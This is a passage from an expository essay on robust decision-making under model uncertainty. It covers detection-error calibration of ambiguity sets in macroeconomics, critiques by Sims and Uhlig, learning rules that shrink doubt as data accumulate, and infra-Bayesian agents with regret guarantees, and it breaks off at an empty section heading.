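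This protection holds only while θ is fixed. A planner who recalibrates θ for each problem has a different risk aversion in each, and choices across problems may again fit no single set of preferences. A hard limit on relative entropy does not always give this protection, even within one problem, because the implied θ varies from plan to plan.

Sims granted that the maxmin rule can explain behaviour that Bayesian theory cannot, which leaves its role in models of asset prices largely untouched. For policy, he treated it as a shortcut for finding priors. The worst-case model may resemble something that the policymaker half believes but had not considered. If it makes no obvious sense, the policymaker should discard it. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent similarly suggest tracing how the worst-case distributions change as caution increases, to learn which errors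 deserve most concern. On this reading, a detection-error probability is a first screen, and the decision maker still has to examine the model that passes it.

### Convenient errors and important ones

Sims also thought that robust control in monetary policy guarded against the wrong errors. He considered two uncertainties more important than the exact coefficients of a model: whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, and how easily an economy could slide into a deflation that the central bank could not stop. The studies he reviewed, including one by Hansen and Sargent, used linear models that ignored the zero lower bound on interest rates and treated output above its normal level as just as harmful as output below it.

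Part of the trouble came from writing models as deviations from a steady state. Suppose that a policymaker wants $ax$ to be as close as possible to an observed target $y$, where $x$ is the policy and $a$ its uncertain effect, with mean $\bar a$ and variance $s^2$. With a squared loss, the best policy is

$$x=\frac{\bar a}{\bar a^2+s^2}\,y .$$

Suppose $\bar a = 1$ and $s = 0.2$, and $y$ averages 10 and typically varies by 1. Uncertainty about $a$ then reduces the response to typical news from 1 to 0.96 and the average policy from 10 to 9.6. A model in deviations from the steady state captures the 0.04 reduction in the response but misses the 0.4 reduction in the average policy.

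Sims worried that results from robust control exercises would stay close to those of the reference model, and that the language of robustness would then make policymakers complacent. This is a criticism of the reference models, and better models could answer it. But a low detection-error probability would not have revealed the problem, because the test compares only models that someone has written down.

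Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003), in *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, tested how much it matters which parts of its model a central bank doubts. They used Sargent's account of American inflation in the 1970s, in which a central bank keeps re-estimating the relation between inflation and unemployment and mistakes it for a trade-off it can exploit. Inflation rises until the apparent trade-off disappears from the data. A run of chance shocks then leads the bank to bring inflation down, and the cycle starts again. When the bank guarded against unspecified errors, the cycles became worse. When it allowed for ordinary sampling error in its estimates, almost nothing changed. It did better than a bank without doubts only when it guarded against errors in the right parameters, and then only for some settings.

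Alexei Onatski and Noah Williams made a related point in 2003 with a case in which small changes in a model's parameters destabilise an economy run by a rule of Hansen and Sargent's type. A simple example shows why a limit on relative entropy may give no warning of such a danger. Let the gap between inflation and its target follow

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-b\,u_t+\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $u$ is the policy instrument and ε is a standard normal shock. Under the reference model $b$ is 1, and the rule $u_t=x_t$ removes the existing gap every quarter. Doubts about the distribution of ε do not change this rule. As Uhlig explains, a small shift in the shock does no first-order harm when policy is already at its best, so the imaginary opponent gains nothing by paying the entropy cost.

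Now suppose that $b$ is really 2.1. Under the new rule, the gap is multiplied by −1.1 each quarter, so it swings more and more widely. Past data might not have revealed the error. If the bank had moved its instrument by only 0.2 in either direction each quarter, for reasons unrelated to the gap, a test on 100 quarters would confuse the two values of $b$ about 14 per cent of the time. Yet every finite limit on discounted entropy excludes $b = 2.1$, because under the new rule the squared shift grows by 21 per cent a quarter, much faster than discounting shrinks it. Simulating the test with the new rule in force, as modellers usually do, would also show the error to be easy to detect, but the bank would detect it by destabilising the economy.

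Hansen and Sargent can answer that a bank with doubts about $b$ should put those doubts in the model. In the paper that Uhlig discusses, they do so and find that the policymaker becomes more cautious than one with an ordinary prior over $b$. The answer is sound, but it requires the modeller to know what to doubt, because the error rate determines only how much doubt to allow.

### Rare disasters

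Uhlig sees no general reason why policymakers should fear only alternatives that are hard to detect. He thinks central bankers care less about fine-tuning than about avoiding deflation or economic collapse, even if such an event would be easy to see once it happened.

He gives an example in which a policy usually has an effect of ordinary size but occasionally has one a thousand times larger. The chance of the huge effect is $e^{-10{,}000}$, effectively zero, under the reference model and about 1 in 400 under the alternative. The relative entropy of the alternative is about 25 per draw, about the same as shifting the mean of a normal shock by seven standard deviations. That is about 1,800 times the entropy per quarter that the consumption example allows at an error rate of 10 per cent.

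Uhlig takes this to mean that the alternative is easy to distinguish, but that is true only after the disaster has happened. Before then, the alternative is as hard to detect as one that allows an event the reference model rules out. The error rate is 39 per cent with 100 draws and takes about 650 draws to fall to 10 per cent. The detection standard would therefore keep this alternative in the set, although the entropy limit removes it.

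Uhlig's other example shows the opposite defect. He replaces the usual loss, $y^2$, with $e^{y^2}-1$, which is almost identical for moderate values of $y$ but grows far faster for large ones. If $y$ has a normal distribution with a small variance, the expected loss is finite. If it has Student's *t* distribution with a million degrees of freedom, which is indistinguishable from a normal distribution in any realistic sample, the expected loss is infinite whatever the policymaker does. This alternative is close to the reference model by any statistical measure, so even a tight limit admits it, and the worst case then gives no guidance. Uhlig concludes that the way we measure the distance between models should depend on the policymaker's objective.

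He also warns against equating robustness with inaction. A driver who sees a truck approaching on a narrow road should swerve, and a policymaker who fears a meltdown may similarly have good reason to act forcefully. A calibrated error rate limits the worst case the policymaker considers, but the rest of the problem determines whether the response is bold or timid.

### A number that people can argue about

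A modeller who sets $p$ at 10 per cent instead of choosing θ directly has still chosen a number. This is still an improvement, because economists can debate an error rate as a standard of evidence. In some problems, however, the conclusions depend entirely on the rate chosen.

Barlevy studies a policymaker who wants to offset a disturbance $x$ with an instrument whose effect per unit is uncertain. If the ambiguity set is an interval of positive effects centred on the estimate, the maxmin policy is to respond as fully as if the estimate were exact. If the interval includes zero or negative effects, the maxmin policy is to do nothing, since any response could make matters worse.

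Suppose the estimated effect is 1, with a standard error of 0.4. At an error rate of 20 per cent, the set includes effects within 1.68 standard errors, from 0.33 to 1.67, and the policymaker offsets the whole disturbance. At 10 per cent, it includes effects within 2.56 standard errors, from −0.03 to 2.03, and the policymaker does nothing. The policy switches at an error rate of about 10.6 per cent. Close to that point, the worst losses from the two policies are almost equal, so the maxmin rule gives no strong reason to prefer either, but the choice would noticeably affect the economy.

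The arbitrary choice of the error rate $p$ does most harm when a policy changes abruptly at some point within the range that reasonable people accept. Economists have used error rates on both sides of that point. Reporting the policy for a single $p$ would hide the switch, whereas tracing it over the whole range, as Hansen and Sargent recommend for their measures of caution, would reveal it. In the consumption example the results change smoothly with $p$, so a reader who prefers another error rate can read the result for that rate off the curve.

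### More than two models and unequal mistakes

Anderson and colleagues concede that the test is too simple. It compares only two models, gives them equal prior probabilities, treats both kinds of mistake alike, and forces a decision after a fixed number of observations. These simplifications do not all shift the answer in the same direction.

Pairwise calibration makes the set too small in one respect, because it tests the reference model against one named alternative, and an unspecified error is harder to detect. Suppose that an economy has ten independent shocks and that the mean of any one of them might have shifted by an amount that a pairwise test would miss 10 per cent of the time. A statistician who considers all ten alternatives and picks the most likely model will reject a true reference model 65 per cent of the time, because each alternative adds another chance of a false alarm.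 The shift would have to be 40 per cent larger to keep both the false-alarm rate and the chance of missing it at 10 per cent.

Freedom to stop early has the opposite effect, because a test that ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs fewer observations on average, as Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s. For the shift of 0.167 in the consumption example, such a test achieves an error rate of 10 per cent in about 126 quarters on average, instead of the 235 a fixed sample requires.

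Unequal losses move the cut-off. If missing the worst-case model does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a statistician who minimises expected harm should accept the worst case even when the data are up to ten times as likely under the reference model. For the same shift and 235 quarters, this statistician misses the worst case 1.5 per cent of the time but rejects a true reference model 35 per cent of the time. The average of the two rates no longer describes the problem well, and a modeller would do better to set each rate separately, as Balter and Pelsser do.

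Unequal priors complicate the calibration. If the decision maker thinks the reference model is ten times as likely as the alternative, choosing the reference model without any data is wrong only 9 per cent of the time. A threshold of 10 per cent would then exclude every alternative before the first observation. Equal priors avoid this because an error rate of 50 per cent then means that the models cannot be told apart. They are used to make the test a measure of distance between models and should not be read as the decision maker's beliefs.

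Anderson and colleagues point to bounds like Chernoff's that cover several models and let a statistician wait for more data. They note that these extensions can be posed as Bayesian problems with explicit losses and prior probabilities. A decision maker who could supply those priors would need the maxmin rule less, so the crude test suits its intended user better than the extensions do.

### Doubt among models and doubt about all of them

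Uhlig wonders which of Hansen and Sargent's results depend on using relative entropy and which would hold for other measures of distance. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, provide a framework that allows many such measures. They distinguish *structured models*, which have a scientific or economic rationale, from *unstructured models*, which have none and serve only to represent the ways in which the structured ones could be wrong. If $Q$ is the set of structured models and $c(p,q)$ measures the distance from a structured model $q$ to any other model $p$, the decision maker values an action $f$ at

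$$V(f)=\min_{p}\Big\{\int u(f)\,dp+\min_{q\in Q}c(p,q)\Big\}.$$

The structured models, those in $Q$, carry no penalty, while an unstructured model carries a penalty that grows with its distance, measured by $c$, from the nearest structured one. If $c$ is relative entropy multiplied by a positive number λ and $Q$ contains one model, this is Hansen and Sargent's penalty problem. As λ goes to infinity, the unstructured models are excluded and the criterion becomes the maxmin rule over $Q$. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore regard the maxmin rule as the choice of someone who is unsure which structured model is right but does not fear that all of them are wrong.

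Their framework also covers the Gini index, half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and one. With this measure, the penalty problem is equivalent to using the mean of the payoff minus its variance divided by 2λ, as long as that criterion never ranks a better outcome below a worse one. In the consumption example, switching from relative entropy to the Gini index at the same penalty leaves the mean shift at −0.167 and lowers the variance of the shock by about 3 per cent. The answer to Uhlig's question is therefore reassuring for small shifts in normal shocks. For his disaster, the Gini index is even less suitable than relative entropy, because squaring the huge likelihood ratio puts the alternative still further away.

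The better remedy is to put the disaster in $Q$, where it carries no penalty. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box's advice that it is "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". Their distinction lets a decision maker list the major dangers explicitly in $Q$ and use λ for the minor ones.

It also splits the question of size in two, since someone must now choose both $Q$ and λ, and the axioms determine neither. Hansen and Sargent similarly separate doubt about which weights to give a family of models from doubt about the models themselves, with a parameter for each. They also acknowledge that, when the unknown state is a model's parameters, the axioms economists had used to justify their original penalty rule represent doubt about the weights rather than the fear of misspecification that had motivated Hansen and Sargent.

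A modeller who calibrates the two doubts separately can easily allow too much doubt in total. Suppose $Q$ contains every average growth rate that passes the 10 per cent test against the estimate of 1.98 per cent, so that its lowest member is 1.65 per cent. If λ then permits another shift of the same size around each member, the worst case is 1.31 per cent. A direct test of that figure against the estimate would err only 0.5 per cent of the time. To keep the combined worst case at 10 per cent, the modeller could allow each doubt only half the shift, which corresponds to an error rate of 26 per cent.

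Disasters in $Q$ are a harder problem because the data limit how often they can happen but not how bad they can be. With 235 quarters in which none has occurred, any disaster with a chance of up to about 0.7 per cent a quarter passes the 10 per cent test. A modeller who admitted every disaster that passed would bring back the unlimited caution that the calibration was meant to prevent. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues require structured models to have a substantive motivation. The size of $Q$ therefore depends on economic or scientific arguments about what could plausibly go wrong, and a detection test can only rule out models that those arguments have suggested.

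## Whether the set should shrink as data accumulate

The original method uses the sample length to set the size of the ambiguity set, but does not revise that size as data accumulate. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the consumption household with 235 quarters of data fears a mean shift of 0.167, and it continues to do so however many observations follow. After another 235 quarters, in about 2065, a test would miss a shift of that size only 3.5 per cent of the time. If the household reapplied the 10 per cent standard then, it would fear a shift of only 0.118.

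### The argument from discounting

Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose not to shrink the set as data accumulate. Their decision maker discounts the future and worries about models that only a very long record could rule out. Better knowledge would arrive so late that the decision maker treats the doubt as permanent and does not use new data to improve the model.

At a fixed error rate, the household needs another 705 quarters of data to halve the shift. With a discount factor β of 0.995, a payoff that far away has a weight of only 0.03. But the shift starts to shrink long before then, and the earlier reductions are discounted less. If the household re-sizes its set every quarter and its estimate of average growth stays the same, the loss of discounted log consumption that it fears is 78 per cent of the loss from a permanent shift.

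| Record so far | Discount factor β | Extra quarters needed to halve the shift | Weight of a payoff at that date | Feared loss with re-sizing, as a share of the permanent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 quarters | 0.995 | 705 | 0.03 | 78% |
| 235 quarters | 0.999 | 705 | 0.49 | 54% |
| 40 quarters | 0.995 | 120 | 0.55 | 51% |

Treating doubt as permanent is a tolerable approximation for an impatient household with a long record, but a poor one for a patient household or one with only ten years of data.

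Treating the doubt as permanent also fails when data arrive quickly. After 100 daily arrivals, the decision maker in the ferry example declined the thin bet, which pays 100 euros if the ferry is on time and costs 120 if it is late. If 60 per cent of arrivals continue to be punctual, about 540 arrivals in total are enough to make the bet acceptable at the same error rate. That takes less than 15 more months, and at the household's discount rate a payoff then is worth 98 per cent of the same payoff today. A decision maker who treated the doubt as permanent would keep refusing the bet every day, even after the data had made it acceptable.

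Discounting also justifies less than the original method assumes. It gives today's household a reason to ignore most future learning when it plans, but it doesn't justify the household of 2065 ignoring the 470 quarters of data it will already have.

### Slow averages and fast volatility

Hansen (2007), in *Beliefs, Doubts and Learning*, explains why some features of an economy take a long time to learn. The error rate of the best test eventually falls at the Chernoff rate, regardless of the prior odds or how heavily each kind of mistake is weighted. For a mean shift of 0.167, that rate is only 0.35 per cent per quarter, so the error rate eventually halves about every 200 quarters.

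Persistence in consumption growth is also hard to detect. Hansen compares a model in which consumption growth has a small, slow-moving component with one in which growth is independent from quarter to quarter. With 100 quarters of data, a statistician would choose the wrong model more than 20 per cent of the time, and with 200 quarters, about 10 per cent of the time. It takes around 500 quarters to choose with confidence.

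Volatility is much easier to learn than average growth. If the alternative is a doubling of the standard deviation of the shocks, a test on eight quarters of data would err about 9 per cent of the time. For a change in average growth to be as easy to detect in eight quarters, growth would have to fall by 0.95 standard deviations, from 0.495 per cent a quarter to almost zero. Monthly data over the same two years would reduce the error rate for volatility to about 1 per cent, provided the monthly shocks were independent, but would not help with average growth.

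A decision maker who doubts both features should therefore let each doubt shrink at its own speed. A single permanent limit would make the decision maker fear volatilities that a few years of data had already ruled out. If volatility itself can change, it is reasonable to fear a recent change, but old data can still limit how often such changes could plausibly occur.

### Separate doubts about the dynamics and the estimate

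In *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment* (Hansen and Sargent, 2005), the decision maker learns about a hidden part of the state, such as a household's permanent income, an unknown coefficient, or an indicator of which of two models of inflation and unemployment is correct. The decision maker applies Bayes' law to the observed signals, using the reference model, to get a probability distribution $q(z)$ over the hidden state $z$.

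The decision maker may distrust the dynamics of the economy given $z$, or the estimate $q$ itself. Each doubt has its own penalty. If $V$ is next period's value, the first step guards against wrong dynamics for each possible hidden state:

$$V_1(z)=-\theta_1\log E\big[\exp(-V/\theta_1)\mid z\big].$$

The second step guards against a wrong estimate:

$$V_2=-\theta_2\log\int \exp\big(-V_1(z)/\theta_2\big)\,q(z)\,dz.$$

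The decision maker completely trusts the dynamics when $\theta_1$ is infinite and the estimate when $\theta_2$ is infinite. One weakness is that the decision maker still updates $q$ with a model he or she distrusts. If the model is wrong about how signals relate to the hidden state, $q$ will also be wrong, and $\theta_2$ has to allow for that error.

Suppose the hidden state is average growth in the random-walk model and the household began with no opinion about it. After $t$ quarters, the variance of its estimate is $\sigma^2/t$. The gap between the worst-case and ordinary estimates is proportional to this variance and inversely proportional to $\theta_2$. If $\theta_2$ stays fixed, a record four times as long cuts this gap to a quarter, whereas holding the detection-error probability fixed would only halve it. To keep that probability constant, a modeller must therefore lower $\theta_2$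 as data accumulate. Doubt about the dynamics does not shrink if $\theta_1$ stays fixed.

### A household that cannot choose between two models

Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty*, apply both doubts to American consumption from 1948 to 2009. Their household considers a long-run risk model, in which 99 per cent of any change in expected growth persists into the next quarter, and a second model in which about half does. The household starts with even odds on the two models, updates them every quarter by Bayes' law, and ends with even odds again.

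Hansen and Sargent chose parameters to give the two models virtually the same likelihood. They also gave both models the same shock variance, because a continuous record would otherwise distinguish them immediately. With that variance fixed, a third model, in which about 83 per cent of a change survives, fits the data best, but the household does not consider it. The example illustrates how the household behaves when data cannot settle a question, but it does not prove that data cannot settle this one.

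The household then shifts the odds towards the model with the lower value by multiplying each model's probability by $\exp(-U/\theta_2)$, where $U$ is the value of consumption under that model. At the calibrated $\theta_2$, the fixed parts of the two values differ enough to turn even odds into more than 100 to 1 in favour of the long-run risk model. The odds also vary with the difference between the two models' current growth forecasts. After bad news, the long-run risk model predicts a long period of low growth, so the gap between the values widens and the household shifts the odds further towards that model, while good news narrows the gap. The household therefore acts as if bad news lasts and good news fades, and the price of uncertainty tends to rise when growth is weak.

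Hansen and Sargent first choose $\theta_1$ to give an error rate of 40 per cent for a statistician who could observe the hidden state, then choose $\theta_2$ to bring the overall error rate down to 20 per cent. Other pairs of penalties give the same 20 per cent but lead to different behaviour, so with two kinds of doubt, one error rate does not determine how cautious the household is. With the chosen pair, the price of uncertainty is sometimes negative, because good news about consumption can make the household more worried about which model is right. If they remove the doubt about dynamics and lower $\theta_2$ to keep the overall error rate at 20 per cent, the price is always positive.

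### Testing every theory again

In both papers the ambiguity comes from penalties around a single Bayesian estimate. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, instead use the data directly to determine which models stay in the set. They begin with an urn of five balls. A coin toss determines whether one ball is black or white, and that ball stays in the urn permanently. Before each draw, a new administrator who knows nothing of earlier draws replaces the other four balls and must include at least one of each colour. Someone who watches many draws can hope to learn the colour of the permanent ball, but has no reason to think that past administrators' choices indicate what the next one will do.

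A theory in this model combines a prior over the permanent ball with a guess about what each past administrator did. The decision maker keeps a theory if the probability of the observed draws under it is at least a fraction α of their probability under the best theory. The decision maker repeats this test on the full list of theories after every draw, so a theory that failed earlier can return. The set usually shrinks, but a surprising draw can make it larger. With α at 0.001, the range of probabilities for a black permanent ball is wider after 20 draws than after 5, even if 60 per cent of draws are black throughout.

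When the only unknown is a constant mean, this test is closely related to detection-error calibration. The test keeps every mean within $\sqrt{-2\log\alpha}$ standard errors of the sample average. Calibrating to a detection-error probability $p$ keeps every mean within $2z$ standard errors, where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The two sets are the same if $\alpha=\exp(-2z^2)$. A detection-error probability of 10 per cent corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.037, and Epstein and Schneider's $\alpha$ of 0.15 corresponds to a detection-error probability of about 16 per cent.

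Their investor uses this rule to learn the average return on American shares from data starting in 1926. The investor puts 5.8 per cent of wealth in shares at the end of 1976 and 59.3 per cent at the end of 2004. By their formula, about 28 percentage points of this increase came from shrinking doubt and the rest from a higher estimate of the average return. If the doubt had stayed at its 1976 size, the investor would have held about 31 per cent in 2004, so permanent doubt can roughly halve an investor's holding of shares over a working life.

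A Bayesian investor with the same logarithmic utility and no initial opinion responds only to the estimated return, regardless of how many observations went into it. To match the cautious investor's holdings in both years, a Bayesian would have had to start in 1926 almost certain that shares would return less than the safe asset, and would then have bet against shares in every year before 1963.

Doubt about the urn never disappears completely. If more than half of a long series of draws are black, the decision maker becomes practically certain that the permanent ball is black. But the next administrator could include one to three black balls among the other four, so the chance of a black draw remains between 40 and 80 per cent. Even after a million draws of which 60 per cent were black, the decision maker would judge a bet on black as if the chance of winning were 40 per cent.

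This is sensible if the administrators can change their behaviour. If they cannot, it is the original over-caution again, and more data will not correct it. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that the modeller decides in advance what the decision maker can learn. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* lets ambiguity persist even with a single unchanging urn, to fit experiments in which people kept violating the sure-thing principle. That may describe people well, but it does not show that they are right to remain in doubt.

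### A plan that next year's investor rejects

Resizing the set can lead a decision maker to reject earlier plans. Suppose that an investor can take one bet this year and another next year. Under the reference model, the payoffs are independent and normal, each with a mean of 70 euros, and their standard deviations are 300 euros for the first bet and 400 for the second. The investor sets a single limit on relative entropy across the two years, which allows mean shifts $w_1$ and $w_2$ as long as $w_1^2+w_2^2\le 0.04$.

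In the worst case, the first bet alone is worth $0.2\times300$, or 60 euros, less than its average, which leaves 10 euros. Taking both bets lowers the total by $0.2\times\sqrt{300^2+400^2}$, or 100 euros, and leaves 40, so the investor plans to take both. Next year only the second bet remains. If the investor sets the same limit again, the worst case lowers that bet's value by $0.2\times400$, or 80 euros, to −10, so the investor refuses it.

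This year's plan spread one limit across two bets, with a shift of 0.12 on the first and 0.16 on the second. Next year, the investor applies the whole limit to the second bet. An investor who allowed only the remaining 0.16 would value that bet at 6 euros and accept it as planned. Keeping the original set and updating every model in it by Bayes' law does not solve the problem, because the set includes a model with no shift in the first year and a shift of 0.2 in the second.

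A fixed penalty θ avoids the conflict here. It lowers the value of each bet by the bet's variance divided by 2θ, whatever other bets the investor takes, so the second bet has the same value in both years. Some inconsistency can remain in problems with hidden states. Hansen and Sargent find that worst-case beliefs about these states can conflict from one date to the next, although worst-case beliefs about observable quantities do not.

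### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider proposed a different remedy in 2003. The decision maker specifies, for every date and history, a set of distributions for the next observation only. The full ambiguity set, called *rectangular*, contains every model that can be built by choosing one distribution from each of these sets. With such a set, the decision maker can work backwards from the last date, taking the worst case one step at a time, and later choices will agree with the original plan.

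In the example, a rectangular set would allow each shift to reach 0.2 regardless of the other. In the worst case, the pair of bets is then worth nothing, while the first alone is still worth 10 euros. The investor plans to take only the first bet and next year does not want to change that plan. This consistency comes from greater caution, because the set now includes a model in which both shifts are 0.2, which has twice the entropy that the original limit allowed.

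In continuous time the extra caution has no limit. Relative entropy depends on how long a shift lasts as well as its size, so a very large shift fits within any entropy limit if it is brief enough. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the consumption household's limit on discounted entropy is 2.78, which allows expected growth to drop by 10 standard deviations for about five days. A rectangular set that allows this drop at one moment must allow it at every moment, so it would include a model in which consumption falls by about 4.5 per cent a quarter for ever. A shorter drop could be larger still. Hansen and Sargent prove that a rectangular set containing every model within an entropy limit, however tight, must include essentially every model that their framework can represent. They decline to enlarge the set in this way, following the statistician I. J. Good, who held that a minimax decision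 is reasonable only if the worst case it is based on is reasonable.

Their proof rules out making an entropy limit rectangular, but it does not exclude small rectangular sets of another kind. Balter and Pelsser's cap on the size of the shift at every instant produces a rectangular set. The cap can also shrink on a schedule announced in advance without causing inconsistency, because today's plan takes tomorrow's smaller set into account. Epstein and Schneider's learning rule also avoids inconsistency, because the investor knows in advance how each possible history will change the set.

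Planning for future learning can lead an investor to hold shares even after they have done badly. Suppose that over five years of data, shares have returned 15 percentage points a year less than the safe asset. An investor who looks only at the next trading period holds no shares, but one with a ten-year horizon puts almost 30 per cent of wealth in them. The long-horizon investor expects to profit eventually by betting against shares. Good returns would weaken the case for that bet, so the investor holds some shares now as insurance against them.

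### Learnable parameters and the fear that remains

In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, Hansen and Sargent (2019) use a rectangular set for some doubts and an entropy penalty for the rest. The set contains structured models that differ in parameters such as the persistence of growth. To keep the set from growing without limit, they restrict how fast relative entropy can build up at each moment rather than only its total. This excludes brief but enormous departures like the five-day collapse.

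As in the framework of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, unstructured models carry a penalty for their distance from this set. If $u$ is the shift under an unstructured model and $\Xi_t$ is the set of shifts that the structured models allow at time $t$, the penalty at that moment is proportional to

$$\theta\min_{s\in\Xi_t}|u-s|^2 .$$

Because these penalties add up moment by moment, the investor's plans remain consistent over time. The worst case changes with the state of the economy, as the investor fears that low growth will last and that high growth will soon fall back.

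Hansen and Sargent (2020), in *Structured Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, allow the parameters of the structured models to vary over time in unknown ways, in which case past data may be of little use in predicting their next values. If a modeller thinks the parameters are constant, data can narrow the structured set while the penalty still covers other errors. The modeller could also raise the penalty when the structured models have predicted well, although that record is weak evidence about the effects of a policy that nobody has tried.

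Suppose the consumption household divides its shift of 0.167 equally between uncertainty about average growth and fear of other errors, and only the first shrinks as data accumulate. After 940 quarters, the first half has shrunk to 0.042 and the second is still 0.084. The household now fears a total shift of 0.125, and a test on its data would miss a constant shift of that size only 2.7 per cent of the time, well below the household's 10 per cent standard.

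With enough data, any constant shift in average growth will fail the detection test, so a fear that never shrinks must concern a departure that can change from one period to the next. Like the choices of the urn's administrators, such a departure cannot be predicted from a long record of past ones. The modeller must justify the claim that the departure can change in this way, since the length of the record no longer limits the fear.

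## How infra-Bayesian agents confine pessimism to what they have not learned

Epstein and Schneider's modeller decides in advance what the decision maker can learn. In infra-Bayesianism, this depends more on the data. The agent considers many hypotheses, some of which make predictions about more of the world than others, and learns which hold.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

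Most guarantees in learning theory assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy explained why an agent in the real world cannot meet this condition. The agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. The world contains the agent, so none of these hypotheses can describe the whole world.

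*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an online essay from 2023, describes an agent that observes a sequence of bits and assumes that each is an independent draw with the same unknown bias. In every round the agent takes a good action or a bad one, and its choice has no effect on the bits. It takes the bad action as long as the bits run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, then switches permanently to the good action at the first exception. If the bits are independent, the agent makes no more than about 2.2 bad choices on average, whatever the bias. This rule therefore passes any test based on the agent's own hypotheses, but if the bits keep alternating, the agent takes the bad action forever.

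Diffractor and Vanessa propose a weaker assumption, that the environment has some simple properties, however complicated the rest of it may be. A hypothesis then specifies a property, such as "every even-numbered bit is 0", and leaves the odd-numbered bits unconstrained. Formally, it is a credal set that contains every probability distribution with that property. For ten bits, the set includes every distribution over the 32 possible patterns of the five odd-numbered bits. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is in the set, so omitting the odd-numbered bits cannot make it false.

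### Guaranteed value and regret

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines these ideas for repeated decisions. In each round the agent takes an action $a$, observes an outcome $o$ and receives a reward $r(a,o)$. A hypothesis $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to each action. An environment fits $M$ if the distribution of the outcome is in $M(a)$ in every round. The distribution may vary within $M(a)$ from round to round, and it may depend on everything the agent has done so far.

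The *value* of a hypothesis is the best average reward that it guarantees:

$$v(M)=\max_a\ \min_{\mu\in M(a)}E_\mu[r(a,o)].$$

This is the maxmin rule applied to a single hypothesis. The agent's regret over $T$ rounds is the most by which its expected total can fall short of $T$ times this value, if the environment fits $M$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T)=T\,v(M)-\min_{e\ \text{fits}\ M}E_e\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

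Unlike Savage's regret, this regret compares the agent's payoff only with what it could have guaranteed by knowing $M$ from the start. The benchmark is modest because, in a family of problems Appel and Kosoy cite, regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length under any algorithm.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the ferry's chance of being on time stays between 56 and 64 per cent, the hypothesis that it lies between 50 and 70 per cent is true, and so is the hypothesis that it lies between 55 and 65. Under the generous bet, the first hypothesis has a value of 10 euros a day and the second a value of 21. To have low regret against both, an agent must earn nearly 21 euros a day in the long run, because earning only 10 would leave it with high regret against the narrower hypothesis.

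A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if a single algorithm can make the average regret per round approach zero against every hypothesis in the class. The 2023 essay proves that a class is learnable when there are finitely many actions and each hypothesis restricts each round separately. The algorithm takes the action with the highest average reward so far, and tries the others less and less often.

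Suppose that $M$ is true and that action $a^*$ guarantees its value, $v(M)$. Then the average reward from $a^*$ will eventually be at least about $v(M)$, whatever the environment does. The environment can lead the agent to another action only by making that action's average reward at least as high, because the agent switches as soon as that average falls below that of $a^*$. The argument does not require any hypothesis to predict the environment in full.

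The benchmark is pessimistic, but this algorithm never computes a worst case. An agent in a more favorable environment may earn much more reward than the benchmark requires.

### A prior over partial hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis $M_i$ a prior weight $\zeta_i$ and chooses the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i \zeta_i\ \min_{e\ \text{fits}\ M_i}E_{e,\pi}[\text{total payoff}].$$

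Because the minimum is inside the sum, the agent assumes the worst environment within each hypothesis but averages over the hypotheses. This is ordinary Bayesian planning if every hypothesis contains only one environment, and the maxmin rule if there is only one hypothesis.

The weights affect how fast the agent learns more than what it eventually learns. Regret is never negative, so regret against $M_i$ cannot exceed the weighted average regret divided by $\zeta_i$. The 2023 essay shows that if a countable class is learnable and every hypothesis has a positive weight, the policy that is best under the prior learns the whole class as the agent becomes more patient.

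Suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence come from a fair coin and the odd-numbered bits come from some other source. Hypothesis A places no constraint on the odd bits. Hypothesis B adds the constraint that each odd bit has at least a 60 per cent chance of being 1, whatever came before. Before each odd bit, the agent may bet one euro at even odds that it will be 1. Under A, the worst case is that every bet loses, so the most the agent can guarantee is zero, by not betting. Under B, each bet has an expected gain of at least 20 cents.

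Suppose 10,000 odd bits remain and the agent bets on each until it is 20 euros down, then stops. If A is true and the source is hostile, the agent loses 20 euros. If B is true, the chance of ever being 20 euros down is at most $(0.4/0.6)^{20}$, or about 1 in 3,300, so the expected total is within 60 cents of the 2,000 euros that B guarantees. Regret is therefore small under both hypotheses. An agent that also considers hypotheses in which the odd bits become predictable later must still bet occasionally after it stops betting regularly.

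With 10,000 bits to come, this trial is worth making if B has a weight of more than about 1 per cent, but with only one bet left, the agent accepts it only if B has a weight above 83 per cent, because it assumes it would lose under A. A Bayesian who treated the odd bits under A as fair coin tosses would accept that last bet at any positive weight on B.

The agent also needs a way to update without abandoning its plans as the investor with two bets did. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate their solution with a hypothesis that allows two environments. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The first environment pays 1 for naming the side correctly and nothing otherwise. The second pays 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent says. After heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and nothing for "heads". The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an average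 of 0.5. Naming the side correctly guarantees an average of only 0.25.

If the coin lands heads and the agent only updates each environment by Bayes' law, either word could earn nothing, so the agent becomes indifferent and may drop the plan. The infra-Bayesian update records what each environment would have contributed if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. With these included, "heads" guarantees 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0.5, as before. The update achieves consistency by retaining payoffs from events that did not happen, whereas rectangular sets achieve it by admitting more models.

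### Unknown or unknowable

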